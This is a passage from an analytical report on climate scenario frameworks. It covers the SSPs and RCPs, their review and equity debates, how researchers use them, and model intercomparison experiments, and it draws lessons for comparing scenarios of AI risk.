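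Few people have measured how much computing and energy the ordinary runs use. *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science* (Acosta, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements for some of the models in the last round, and a referee called the accounting "perhaps unique". CMIP says the community needs to start measuring computing and energy use systematically.

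An AI pathway would probably avoid most of this expense, because the economic models likely to use it are tiny by comparison. That removes one practical reason for keeping the set of pathways small, but readers would still struggle to compare studies based on dozens of different futures.

### Five years from data to results

The five-year lag between the first scenario data in 2015 and the last climate runs in 2020 delayed research on local impacts. Researchers who study these impacts first have to correct the known biases in a global climate model's output and add local detail, so their work started later still. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that the sixth report's volume on impacts and adaptation made limited use of the new scenarios because too few studies were ready. The volume on physical climate science, which could use the climate runs directly, relied on them heavily.

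The organisers have tried to move faster in the current round. They met in Reading, England, in June 2023, and integrated assessment teams began developing emissions scenarios in September 2024. Climate modellers planned to start the first runs in spring 2026 and finish them in about three months, which would produce the first climate results about two years after the emissions work began. Comparing this with the previous round's five years slightly overstates the improvement, because the five years run to the final simulations, and the modellers in the current round planned to begin further scenarios in June 2026.

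Researchers can update the population and GDP projections in the SSPs without rewriting the five narratives. IIASA and its partners opened a review of new projections in July 2023, and the narratives have stayed the same since the original team wrote them.

### The SSPs come up for review

In February 2026, researchers began a review of the whole framework, called the Scenario Evolution Process. It could lead to minor changes or a fundamental redesign. ICONICS, a committee of researchers that includes several of the people who designed the SSPs, coordinates the review.

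van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues (2026), in *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, set out what they think is wrong with the current set. They call baselines with no climate policy and no climate damage artificial, and say that the SSPs treat equity inadequately. They also find the narratives hard to translate into local decisions. The artificial baselines were deliberate, and a replacement would still have to avoid double counting.

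The current SSPs follow fixed courses to 2100. The organisers are asking whether pathways should include shocks such as pandemics and wars, and whether a society should be able to switch pathways in response to a crisis. These questions would matter at least as much for AI, because a single serious accident or a new law might change the course of development.

The work is moving slowly. A survey of people who make or use scenarios is open until the end of 2026, according to the organisers' *Survey Stocktake and June 30 Community Webinar*. Workshops continue until mid-2027, and an expert meeting later that year is supposed to propose what to do next. The main timetable runs to 2030, but according to the Scenario Evolution Process's *FAQs* page, the work will continue into 2035.

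Volunteers at several institutions started the review, and they say on their website that it "urgently needs support". They are looking for money to pay part-time coordinators and technical staff, hold regional workshops and help people from poorer countries attend. This is a weak position for a framework that many researchers depend on. Funders have paid for studies that use or compare scenarios, but they seem less willing to pay to maintain the scenarios.

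### Who decided which futures counted

A few modelling groups have had great influence over these scenarios. The Dutch model IMAGE contributed to every generation except IS92. The teams behind the four RCPs worked in Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and Austria. Eleven of the 30 models in the fifth report's database supplied 966 of its 1,184 scenarios, or 82%. Of AMPERE's 22 institutions, 20 were in Europe, Japan or the United States, one was in China and one was in India.

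Any researcher could write regional versions of the SSPs, but researchers in rich countries dominate that work too. In the 155 regional studies that Pedde and colleagues reviewed, most first authors worked in Western Europe, the United States, Japan or China, and none worked in Africa. Authors based in the country under study led 68% of all the studies, but 81% of those about richer countries.

These counts of who did the work don't show that different people would have produced different futures. Arguments about carbon removal are better evidence. Many scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C rely on large amounts of bioenergy with carbon capture, in which power plants burn crops or wood and store the carbon dioxide underground. The technology does not exist at anywhere near the scale these scenarios need.

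Critics say this reliance comes from how the models work. Many models calculate the cheapest way to reach a target and discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5%, $1,000 spent on removing carbon in 60 years counts as about $54 today. Minimising discounted cost therefore tends to produce pathways that delay expensive action and remove the carbon later. *Scenarios* reports the worry that such results make carbon removal look inescapable, while the models rarely include futures without economic growth.

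*The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking* (2024) similarly argues that the IPCC's work on cutting emissions leans towards carbon pricing and needs a wider range of models. This problem comes more from the method than from where the modellers work, since a team in Nairobi using the same cost-minimising model would probably get much the same answer. But a team in a poorer country might have asked different questions or built a different model.

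Governments have taken up the argument about fairness between regions. At the UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, India objected that a presentation on equity in scenarios had covered the work of only one group, based in a developed region. Kenya and the Arab Group supported India, while the European Union and the United Kingdom wanted the text to emphasise researchers' progress. India also remarked that a few years earlier even mentioning equity in these talks had been contentious. The final conclusions did not mention equity in scenarios. This account comes from *Controversy over 'Science and Equity' at Bonn Climate Talks* (Chatterjee, 2026), published by the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

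### Opening up the process

The modellers have answered some of this criticism by making their work easier to inspect. IIASA built one database for the RCPs and another for the fifth report. Outsiders can download the results and check, for example, whether a scenario relies on implausible amounts of carbon removal. The IAMC runs a wiki that documents the models, and more teams now publish their code.

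Downloading the data is easier than understanding them. Modellers told Cointe and colleagues that outsiders treated the scenarios as a statistical sample, when each came from a study designed to answer a particular question. Much of what a user needs to know passes informally between people who meet regularly. The 2012 call for scenarios for the fifth report was also limited to contributors with a formal energy-economy or integrated assessment model, which most research groups in poorer countries didn't have.

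More people now have a say in the design of climate scenarios. For the current round, the organisers enlarged their steering committee, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people in late 2023, and invited public comments in May 2024. The published design has authors based in Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. But Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios don't explicitly explore different assumptions about justice, because the set is meant to study broad global relationships. In its *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, the IAMC asks modellers to fill some of that gap with scenarios about equity and justice for the next IPCC report.

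Conferences have also grown. IIASA's *Forum on Scenarios for Climate and Societal Futures* (2022) records more than 500 participants from 33 countries. Four of the 20 people on its scientific steering committee worked in developing countries (Brazil, Cuba, India and South Africa).

The working group that leads the SSP review described itself as "heavily focused on the Global North" in the IAMC's *Call for SEP Working Group members*, which sought at least five new members by the end of July 2026. By the autumn it listed five new members, including Laura Pereira of the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. A committee's membership can be changed in a few months, but building modelling teams in countries that have none, which is closer to what India asked for in Bonn, would take much longer.

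Wider consultation also takes time. In the current climate round, fifteen months passed between the first meeting and the start of work on emissions. That delay is tolerable for scenarios that run to 2100, but at the recent pace of AI progress, a draft's starting point would already be badly out of date when people commented on it.

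## What the published literature shows about use and comparability

Researchers took up the SSPs quickly. A team of 20, including several of the framework's designers, found 1,378 analyses from 2014 to 2019 that used or developed the SSPs, leaving out papers that used only the RCPs (IIASA, 2020). The underlying data are public in NASA's *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Literature Database, v1, 2014-2019*, which lists slightly fewer articles (1,360). Its compilers searched Google Scholar, checked by hand which papers made substantial use of the SSPs, and recorded which pathways each one used.

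More than half of the studies were about the effects of climate change and how people might adapt to them, most often in agriculture, water and health. Few used everything the SSPs offer:

| Part of the SSPs | Studies using it | Share of the 1,378 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population projections | Over 890 | 65% |
| GDP projections | Over 780 | 57% |
| Narratives | Over 580 | 42% |
| Urbanisation projections | Over 160 | 12% |
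| Education projections | Over 60 | 4% |

Most users of the SSPs wanted ready-made figures for population and GDP, and fewer than half drew on the narratives behind them. Two papers that cite SSP3 may therefore share only a population projection.

Use kept growing after the review. *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Literature Database, Version 2, 2020-2021 (Preliminary Release)* (Green, Fagerströ and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,134 articles from two years, or about 570 a year compared with about 230 a year before. Some of that increase probably comes from a wider search, which covered seven other catalogues as well as Google Scholar. The two databases together list about 2,500 articles. *The SSP-RCP scenario framework* (O'Neill, 2023) gives a lower total of about 2,200 for the same eight years. These counts stop at 2021, and the Scenario Evolution Process is still surveying researchers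 about how they use the SSPs.

None of these figures measures the share of climate research that uses the SSPs. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC's group on impacts and adaptation assessed a very varied literature, most of which was not based on scenarios. A few thousand papers is a lot for one framework, but many researchers who could have used it did not.

### Favourite pathways and unlikely pairs

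In 715 of the studies, researchers combined an SSP with an RCP, as the designers of the scenario matrix had intended. They used all five SSPs and forcing levels from 1.9 to 8.5 W/m². SSP2 accounted for 30% of the uses, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. RCP8.5 was the most common forcing level, at 29%. An even split there would be about 25%, because climate modellers had finished runs for only the four original RCPs. Neither imbalance is extreme, but the use of RCP8.5 was contentious because critics came to see its emissions as implausibly high.

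Many studies also paired societies and climates that were incompatible in the integrated assessment models, such as SSP3 with 2.6 W/m². IIASA reports that the reviewers urged more care, especially with studies that paired RCP8.5 with a society pursuing sustainable development.

The reviewers didn't regard all these studies as mistaken. Some looked only a few decades ahead, and others took a single figure from an SSP, such as population growth, or used the pathways to test how sensitive a result was. Researchers also sometimes have good reason to run an unlikely pair, because separating the effects of poverty from those of warming requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Such a pair becomes misleading when someone reads it as a future that could happen.

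### What assessors could do with common baselines

Byers, Gidden and colleagues (2018), in *Global exposure and vulnerability to multi-sector development and climate change hotspots*, show what this kind of separation can achieve. They scored 14 indicators of risk to water, energy and land, including drought, heat and crop yields, from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk) across a map of the world at 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C of warming. They then combined the scores into maps of places that face several risks at once, and added projections of where people would live in 2050, and on what incomes, under SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3.

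The number of people exposed to several risks at once ranged from 0.8 billion in SSP1 at 1.5°C to 4.7 billion in SSP3 at 3°C. Exposure roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C, and doubled again by 3°C. Among people living on less than $10 a day, whom the researchers called vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times greater in SSP3 than in SSP1. The researchers warn that their nine combinations of society and warming are not equally likely or equally compatible.

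Much of that 8-to-32-fold difference comes from assumptions built into the calculation. Byers and colleagues cite projections in which the number of people vulnerable to poverty in 2050 ranges from 616 million in the most optimistic case to 4.0 billion in a very unequal one, a factor of about 6.5 before climate is included. The result still shows that the assumed course of poverty can matter more than an extra degree of warming, though it doesn't show which course is likely.

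It is also a single study, so it doesn't show that separate teams' results became easier to combine. But it illustrates a division of labour, since the team could use population maps and income projections that other researchers had already built on the SSPs instead of inventing its own.

The IPCC's 2019 report, Climate Change and Land, is a better example of synthesis. It compiled published results on food security and other risks into a table. Experts then judged, over several rounds, how much warming would move each risk from one level to the next, separately for SSP1 and SSP3. The report concluded that the risk of food insecurity depends strongly on social and economic conditions as well as on temperature. The common pathways provided two clearly different societies to compare; without them, the report would have needed its own way to decide which studies had assumed similar worlds. Even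 with shared pathways, the results were not simple to pool, because setting the thresholds from the table took expert judgment.

For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC's impacts group relied heavily on another common measure, the level of global warming. Readers can compare a study of flooding at 2°C with a study of harvests at 2°C even if the two used different emissions scenarios, or different generations of them. Byers and colleagues used the same method. They took most of their climate data from RCP8.5 runs, using the 30 years around the date when each model passed the chosen temperature. In one model that date was 2028, so the years 2014 to 2043 represented a 2°C world. This method can make studies comparable after they are finished, which is an advantage over a baseline that everyone must adopt beforehand. It does not show whether two studies assumed the same incomes or the same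 quality of government.

### Where the common content ran out

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. For its global assessment, it sorted scenarios, including the SSPs, into broad families, and found the lowest risks to biodiversity in the family based on SSP1 with low forcing. But the SSPs were designed around climate change and covered too little of how people and nature depend on each other, so IPBES began developing its own framework. As a result, two major assessment bodies may end up using different scenarios.

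Regional researchers also made the set less uniform by dropping different scenarios. Pedde and colleagues found 40 studies that used four of the five SSPs. Of these, 24 kept SSP4 and dropped SSP2, in several cases because European teams wanted more contrast between their scenarios. In the German city of Flensburg, where local participants wanted "as little change as possible", researchers instead left out SSP4 in favour of a more familiar future like SSP2. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who wants to compare inequality in Flensburg with inequality elsewhere will lack the most relevant scenario, SSP4.

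Comparability was weakest in policy research. The 2020 reviewers found that researchers had studied a wide variety of climate policies with few assumptions in common, which made it hard to draw firm conclusions about any one approach. The SPAs, the framework's common policy packages, were supposed to prevent this, but few researchers used them apart from the modellers who produced the main SSP mitigation scenarios.

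Adaptation fared worst, with adaptation studies making up only 3% of the literature extending the SSPs by 2023, according to figures that Pedde and colleagues cite. A global adaptation package is difficult to write because measures such as sea walls or crop changes depend on local conditions, and researchers often design them with the people they will affect. On a smaller scale, one team wrote four shared adaptation packages for river deltas in Africa and Asia and used them to compare responses across several climates and societies.

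Policy researchers also often needed a baseline that included existing climate policies, which the SSPs leave out. Some teams built their own current-policy scenarios, which brought back the differences in baselines that the framework was meant to remove. The reviewers recommended common reference scenarios that include policy.

A more basic reason the SPAs struggled may be that policy is often what researchers want to study, so borrowing a policy package restricts their work more than borrowing population figures does. If so, AI governance researchers would probably accept common figures for compute much more readily than a common set of regulations.

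### Two thousand scenarios, mostly from one society

The IPCC's mitigation group assesses research on cutting emissions and has by far the largest collection of scenarios. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) describes how the group assembles it. The IPCC issues a public call, and modelling teams submit whatever scenarios they have, which may or may not start from an SSP. A scenario is accepted if it reports certain basic quantities and its emissions and energy figures are consistent with the historical record. One model can supply any number of scenarios. For the Sixth Assessment Report, teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed.

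The IPCC's physical science group, by contrast, takes its climate simulations mostly from CMIP, a project in which the experiments are fixed in advance and each model does the same types of run. Nappo attributes the mitigation group's looser method to the IPCC's wish to stay neutral on policy, which also led it to stop producing scenarios. The IPCC kept control of the baselines for its fourth report but gave it up from the fifth onward.

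About 90% of the scenarios in the sixth report's collection use SSP2. This is partly a success for the common baseline, since nearly everyone assumed the same kind of society without being told to. Differences between these scenarios are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of SSP. But the collection provides little information about how a mitigation strategy would fare in a divided world like SSP3 or a fossil-fuel-dependent one like SSP5. In the middle half of the scenarios, the population in 2100 is a little over 9 billion, compared with nearly 11 billion in the United Nations' 2019 median projection.

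Nappo suggests two reasons for the imbalance. Modellers may have thought SSP2 the most plausible. Low temperatures are also easier to reach in their models from SSP2 than from SSP3 or SSP5, and a run that finds no solution produces no scenario to submit. The second reason is more worrying because it would mean the missing scenarios are disproportionately those in which cutting emissions proved too hard.

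Averages across the collection can't be read as probabilities, because a team that submits more scenarios pulls the average towards its own model. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* describes the same problem and proposes weights to correct for it. Weights can reduce the influence of a team that submits many scenarios, but they can't make up for scenarios missing from the collection because nobody ran them.

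Some conclusions still hold. In every scenario in the collection that met the 1.5°C goal, global emissions peaked before 2025. Nappo considers this good evidence that early action was needed, because teams with different models had tried many routes to the target, including delayed ones. Comparisons between particular scenarios are less reliable. The sixth report compares two 1.5°C scenarios from the same model, and the one based on SSP1 costs considerably less than the one based on SSP2. However, the two also follow different mitigation strategies, so the difference in cost can't be attributed entirely to the kind of society each assumes.

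The most direct evidence on comparability comes from two attempts to work out why scenarios differ, both of which Nappo describes. In 2023, Dekker and colleagues tried to divide the variation in results across a large collection of scenarios between the model, the temperature target and the SSP. They learned something about the effect of the target, but much less about the SSP. The following year, Al Khourdajie and colleagues did better with a set of scenarios that modellers had designed for comparison, and could also see which strategies changed when similar models switched from one SSP to another. Researchers can't measure a baseline's influence if everyone uses the same one, so they need to run the same models with several baselines.

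At an IPCC (2023) workshop in Bangkok, 94 experts from 47 countries discussed using the full set of SSPs to broaden the mitigation scenarios. They recommended research into better ways of assessing scenario collections than treating them as statistical distributions, and wanted the IPCC's working groups to start coordinating earlier. The group discussing advice for modellers ran out of time before agreeing on high-level recommendations.

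### The missing comparison

Nobody has observed how the same decade of climate research would have gone without the SSPs, but researchers already had the SRES scenarios from 2000. Nappo notes that these had become a standard reference for climate modellers and for people studying impacts. Without the SSPs, many of the papers in the databases would probably have used that older set, or an update of it, rather than futures invented by each team. The counts are therefore better evidence that researchers will switch to a newer common set than that they need a common set at all.

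A better test of comparability would take many pairs of papers on the same question, some sharing an SSP and some not, and measure how often a reader could explain why the two papers disagreed. The results would still be hard to interpret, because teams that choose the same SSP may also use similar models or work together. Modellers can avoid this problem by running the same models twice, first with each team's own assumptions and then with common ones.

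## Experiments that gave different models the same inputs

In a model intercomparison, several teams answer the same question with their own models. The organisers write a protocol that sets the question, the years to cover and the format for reporting results. Finding out why the models disagree requires two rounds of runs. Each team first uses its own assumptions, for example about economic growth or the price of solar panels, and then all teams use the same ones. The models don't change between rounds, so any change in the spread of results comes from the inputs.

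If the results cover a range $S_{\text{own}}$ in the first round and $S_{\text{common}}$ in the second, common inputs have removed this share of the spread:

$$1 - \frac{S_{\text{common}}}{S_{\text{own}}}$$

The closer the share is to one, the more of the teams' disagreement came from their inputs rather than from how they modelled the world. The share could also be negative, because harmonising inputs can move models' results further apart. For example, a team whose model tends to give high emissions may have settled on low growth figures that keep its results reasonable, and switching to common figures would then move its results further from the others.

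Many intercomparisons skip the first round, so this share can't be calculated for them. Of the experiments below, only the one on energy models ran both rounds.

### Ten models of world farming

Around 2010, published studies contradicted each other about future food prices. The Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP), which had begun mainly with models of how crops grow, brought in economists in October 2011 to find out why. In November 2012, one of them, van der Mensbrugghe (2012), listed key questions in *The Agricultural Modeling Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP)*, including whether prices would double, or stay flat or fall slightly as they had for most of the previous century.

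Ten teams took part, six with general equilibrium models, which cover the whole economy, and four with partial equilibrium models, which cover only some markets. They used the same figures for population, GDP, the oil price and the part of crop yield growth that the models take as given. The reference scenario used SSP2 without the effects of climate change. In the alternative scenarios, the teams switched to SSP3, added the damage to crops from 8.5 W/m² of forcing or, in the models that could represent it, greatly increased the use of plant material for energy.

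*Why do global long-term scenarios for agriculture differ?* (von Lampe, Willenbockel and colleagues, 2014) reported that average farm prices in the reference scenario changed by between −0.4% and +0.7% a year from 2005 to 2050, depending on the model. Over those 45 years, prices would fall by about a sixth at the lowest rate and rise by more than a third at the highest. A government planning for food security would still not know whether to expect food prices to rise or fall.

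The AgMIP comparison concludes that the variability between models "declines but remains important" once the main assumptions are the same. None of the scenarios let the teams use their own drivers, so AgMIP is weak evidence on how much of the original disagreement came from inputs, but better evidence on how much remains when the inputs are the same.

Some of the apparent disagreement arose because teams defined "world price" differently, and von Lampe and colleagues warn that comparing the prices without allowing for this can mislead. Much of the rest came from elasticities, the numbers in a model that determine how strongly people respond to changes in income or prices. If incomes double, people buy about 15% more food when the income elasticity of demand for food is 0.2, and about 52% more when it is 0.6. Two teams with identical GDP figures can therefore project very different harvests.

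The climate scenarios had a similar outcome. In *Agriculture and Climate Change in Global Scenarios*, Nelson, van der Mensbrugghe and colleagues (2014) found that giving the models the same figures for crop productivity reduced the differences between them. Climate change raised prices in 2050 in every model, but the size of the increase varied a great deal, as did how farmers and consumers adapted. The models also had substantially different parameters for demand, farmed area and yields.

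AgMIP also shows how quickly researchers can use a common set of inputs once someone else has built it. The SSP team presented its first numbers in May 2012, and the AgMIP teams submitted their final results for this phase by that November. They would have needed much longer if they'd had to negotiate population and GDP projections for every country first.

### Six energy models, before and after

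In *Challenges in the harmonisation of global integrated assessment models* (Giarola, Mittal and colleagues, 2021), six teams projected global carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 using their own assumptions, then replaced those assumptions with shared ones in three steps.

| Step | What the teams made common | Models in which it had the most effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society | Population and GDP | GEMINI-E3, MUSE |
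| Costs | Costs, efficiency and lifetimes of technologies, or fossil fuel prices, where the model allowed it | GCAM |
| Policy | Current climate and energy policies, where the model allowed it | GEMINI-E3, GCAM, MUSE |

When the teams used their own assumptions, their results ranged from 37 to 47.3 billion tonnes. After all three steps, they ranged from 36.8 to 39 billion. Common inputs therefore narrowed the range by about 79%, from 10.3 to 2.2 billion tonnes. At first sight, that share of the disagreement came from inputs and the rest from the structure of the models.

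The highest result fell by 8.3 billion tonnes while the lowest barely changed, which suggests that the teams had started from different ideas of a reference run. One model, E3ME, already included many current policies in its baseline. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from teams answering slightly different questions rather than disagreeing. A common baseline is supposed to prevent this confusion, so the result is still good evidence for having one.

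The policy step also differs from the other two because some of the policies were caps on emissions, which directly fix part of the result that the researchers were comparing. If every team has to keep Europe's emissions under the same limit, their figures for Europe will be close even if their models have little in common. The 79% therefore overstates what common figures for population, growth and costs would achieve without policy.

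Model structure accounts for only part of the remaining 2.2 billion tonnes. Giarola and colleagues did not fully harmonise some inputs, such as limits on how fast new technologies can spread and the response of energy demand to income. Teams also added only the policies that their models could represent, so the general equilibrium models, for example, lacked policies on particular transport technologies. More work would probably remove some of this spread, but the models also differ in basic ways. TIAM finds the cheapest energy system over the whole century, whereas MUSE simulates investors with different goals and preferences.

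The measured contribution of each step depends on the order of the steps. A team that imposes an emissions cap first will see little effect when it later changes GDP, because the cap already limits emissions. A fuller test would run every model with every team's inputs, which makes 36 runs for six teams. Comparing the runs would show the effect of the inputs, the effect of the model, and the cases where an input matters only in certain models. This test is difficult because the models don't all accept the same inputs.

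The results for 2030 also had limited room to diverge, because that year was only about a decade away and the teams had aligned their models with records of past emissions. The same models might be much further apart in 2100.

### Why common costs are hard to impose

*Looking under the hood* (Krey, Guo and colleagues, 2019) compared the technology costs that 15 integrated assessment models already used and explained why harmonising them is difficult. Giarola and colleagues later cited it, incorrectly, as a study that harmonised those costs.

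For both solar panels and gas power plants, the highest construction cost in any model was roughly three times the lowest. The assumed lifetime of a coal plant ranged from 30 to 60 years. Some of these differences partly cancel out because models with expensive plants often assume they last longer. Krey and colleagues combined construction, maintenance and lifetime into a cost per unit of electricity, excluding fuel, and the highest figure was still about twice the lowest.

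Outside assessments of the same technologies varied almost as widely as the models did, so an organiser would have no clearly correct number to give everyone. Imposing one of them would make the models agree without making them more accurate.

Sometimes a model also has no single place to put the number. One model has a single type of coal plant that becomes more efficient over the years, while another switches between several types with fixed efficiencies, so a common efficiency figure would mean different things in the two. Other models calculate the cost of solar power, which falls as companies build more panels. In one of these, solar panels in Brazil in 2030 cost about $400 per kilowatt more without climate policy than with it. If an organiser imposed one price for both cases, the modellers would lose the mechanism they had built the model to study.

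Whether a difference in costs matters depends on what researchers are measuring. If one model's costs are half of another's for every technology, both may produce much the same mix of power plants, because only relative costs affect the mix. But their estimates of total investment will differ by a factor of two. Krey and colleagues recommend that teams publish their figures with exact definitions, and they see qualitative guidance like that in the SSPs as a practical direction. These steps are less ambitious than using common inputs, but they at least let readers see where two studies differ.

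### Inputs, settings and code

*Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (Schivley, Barone and colleagues, 2024) went further than the other projects in making models comparable. It compared four models that choose the cheapest combination of power plants, batteries and transmission lines to meet US electricity demand up to 2050, giving all four the same data and settings. The settings are the choices a user makes when setting up a model, such as how many weeks of weather to include or when old plants close.

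When the models shared both inputs and settings, their total costs differed by only 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers varied the settings, costs within each policy scenario generally stayed within about 10% of each other. In these models, users' choices of settings affected the results far more than differences in the code did. Schivley and colleagues argue that much of the variation that earlier comparisons attributed to the models came from differences in settings.

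Emissions and building plans varied more than costs, because quite different power systems can cost nearly the same. The most influential setting was the rule for closing plants. Under current policies, about half of US coal capacity closed immediately when the rule was that plants close once they stop being profitable. Under the alternative rule, plants closed only when they reached a standard age.

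Another setting added realistic limits on how quickly power plants can start up and change their output. This raised emissions under current policies by 4% in 2030 and 10% in 2050, but lowered them by 8% to 12% from 2040 onward in the scenario aiming for net-zero emissions. Because the direction of the effect depends on the policy, a simple adjustment could not correct for a difference in this setting between two studies.

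The close agreement between models helped with policy questions. If the United States built no new transmission lines between regions, emissions in 2050 would be about 55% higher in the net-zero scenario, and costs 4.6% higher. Emissions can rise because the scenario lets power companies exceed the emissions cap by paying $200 a tonne. Results differed more between transmission policies than between models, so readers have good reason to attribute the differences between policies to the policies themselves.

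However, the researchers didn't report how far apart the models' results would have been with each team's usual data. Their experiment separates the effects of settings from those of code very well, but without that comparison it can't show what share of the disagreement between published electricity studies comes from inputs. The four models were also similar, since each one minimises cost. The farm and energy models differed much more from each other, and their results were further apart even with common inputs.

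### Agreement that means too little

A narrower range of results isn't necessarily more reliable, because an error in a shared input affects every model. Schivley and colleagues give an unusually clear example in an appendix. They took their emissions targets from an earlier Princeton study but mistakenly used its 2025 figure for 2027, which made the target 847 million tonnes instead of 494 million, about 70% too high. All four models used this target, and their results agreed closely. Comparing the results could not have revealed the mistake, but four teams working out their own targets would probably have noticed that one was very different.

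The agreement was also partly circular. The researchers compared results, looked for the causes of any differences, changed the models or data, and tried again until no large unexplained differences remained. Most of the causes were errors in the data or unintended differences in settings, so fixing them was reasonable. But because the researchers continued until the models agreed, the final results were bound to show agreement.

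Physical climate modellers have a related problem. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argues that the spread between climate models most likely understates the real uncertainty, because modelling groups have shared methods for years and their models have some of the same defects. In the simplest case, suppose that every model's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and that any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical spread between models is then

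$$s \approx \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.75, the visible spread between models is half the real uncertainty. Researchers can't work out the correlation from the spread, so the paper's UK temperature projections use four different assumed values. Giving the models the same inputs makes this worse because it adds another error that they all share.

Models can also agree on a headline figure while disagreeing about the details behind it. In the experiment by Giarola and colleagues, the six models projected similar total emissions for 2030, but adding current policies increased the use of electricity in transport in GCAM and MUSE and reduced it in TIAM. The agreement on emissions would therefore be of little help to a minister deciding whether to pay for charging stations.

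These are good reasons not to treat harmonised results as a measure of uncertainty, but they aren't reasons to avoid harmonising when the aim is to find out why models disagree. Giarola and colleagues also want harmonisation to explain the differences between models rather than remove them.

### Publishing both sets of runs

Teams can avoid much of the false agreement by publishing their own runs next to the harmonised ones. Their own runs still reflect disagreement about inputs, while the harmonised runs show how much of the disagreement comes from the models. Giarola and colleagues published both, so readers can see the 10.3 billion tonne gap as well as the 2.2 billion tonne one. The extra runs take little extra work for small economic models.

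Some researchers now compare unharmonised results deliberately. *Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (2026) compares eight energy models that use their own inputs, and traces the differences in results to each model's structure and assumptions. It argues that policymakers usually see modelling evidence as separate studies that nobody has aligned. It presents the method as a complement to harmonised comparison. This seems right, because a reader of unharmonised results can often identify plausible reasons for a difference but can't measure how much each one matters.

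Free runs are also only as independent as the teams' assumptions. Once a field has a standard baseline, many teams will use it without being asked, as most did with SSP2 in the IPCC's latest collection. If those teams published runs with their default assumptions next to harmonised ones, both sets would use much the same population and GDP figures. To get independent inputs, organisers would have to pay some teams to develop their own from scratch.

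### What this says about fields without mature models

All these experiments began with working models that teams had built and corrected over many years, and could check against records such as past emissions, harvests and electricity use. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have no comparable record of catastrophes. New models of these risks could agree closely after harmonisation because they all left out the same important mechanism, and there are no historical data that might reveal the omission.

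The farming and energy modellers also mostly agreed on what their inputs meant. Population is the same quantity in every model, and GDP is nearly the same. But "world price" caused confusion in AgMIP, and Krey and colleagues found that a coal plant's efficiency doesn't translate directly from one model to another. AI capability is harder to define than either. Two teams could both enter a time horizon of 100 hours but assume different things about which jobs an AI system can do, and the organisers would wrongly think they had harmonised the input.

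Much AI risk research relies on expert judgment or argument rather than a computer model. A modeller can change one number and rerun a model with everything else fixed, but an expert asked to assume faster AI progress may also change other beliefs, or not fully accept the assumption. The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues is about as close as researchers have come to this kind of experiment with people, and some respondents departed from the scenarios.

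For these reasons, the 79% from the energy experiment is a poor guide to how common inputs would affect AI research. The AgMIP result may be a better guide, because those teams knew less about how people would respond to the inputs than about the inputs themselves. If AI researchers know even less about how capabilities lead to economic change or accidents, most of their disagreement would remain even if they all used the same figures for compute and capabilities.

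Finding mistakes is the benefit most likely to carry over to a young field. Schivley and colleagues traced most of the differences they investigated to faulty data or mismatched settings, and all four models improved during the project. New models probably contain more such mistakes than old ones. Their builders could start looking for these mistakes by running the models on a few simple common inputs, well before anyone agrees on a full set of pathways.

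## How the climate scenarios held up against events

For about fifteen years, climate researchers relied heavily on a very high emissions scenario, RCP8.5, and then on its successor, SSP5-8.5. Many treated it as what would happen without climate policy, although its designers had meant it as a high-end case. In April 2026 the team behind the next round of scenarios called emissions that high implausible and left them out.

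The four RCPs as a set held up better than RCP8.5, the highest of them. Global emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then grew more slowly, and for the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck*. Emissions therefore stayed within the range of the set. This is a modest achievement, because a wide enough range will cover almost anything, but it suggests that the problems came mainly from how people used the high end of the range.

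### What the highest scenario assumed

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a crowded and fairly poor world in which technology improves slowly. In 2100, the population is 12 billion and the average income is about $20,000 in 2005 dollars. Countries trade little energy and rely on their own fuels. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. Over a century, it would fall by about 39% instead of 63%, so an economy of the same size would need about 65% more energy than it would at the historical rate.

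Renewable energy gets cheaper slowly, with costs falling by less than 10% each time capacity doubles. Even at 10%, ten doublings would leave the cost at 35% of its starting level, compared with 11% at a rate of 20%. Total energy demand almost triples. Coal use grows almost tenfold, and companies turn coal into liquid fuel as conventional oil runs short. In later accounts, coal use grows by a factor of between five and six and a half, probably because they start from a year when the world already burned more coal.

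These assumptions looked less strange at the time. When RCP8.5 came out, carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% in a decade, and cleaner alternatives were still expensive in most countries.

SSP5-8.5 reached the same forcing as RCP8.5 with a very different society. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explains that the population in SSP5-8.5 peaks around 2050 and then falls back to about the present level, while incomes grow very fast. Its carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century are about 20% higher than in RCP8.5, but its emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower. Two studies of "an 8.5 world" could therefore assume the same forcing but differ greatly in how many people faced it and how well they could cope.

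### From worst case to business as usual

The designers of the RCPs picked RCP8.5 because it was high, with forcing around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. They also wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four pathways.

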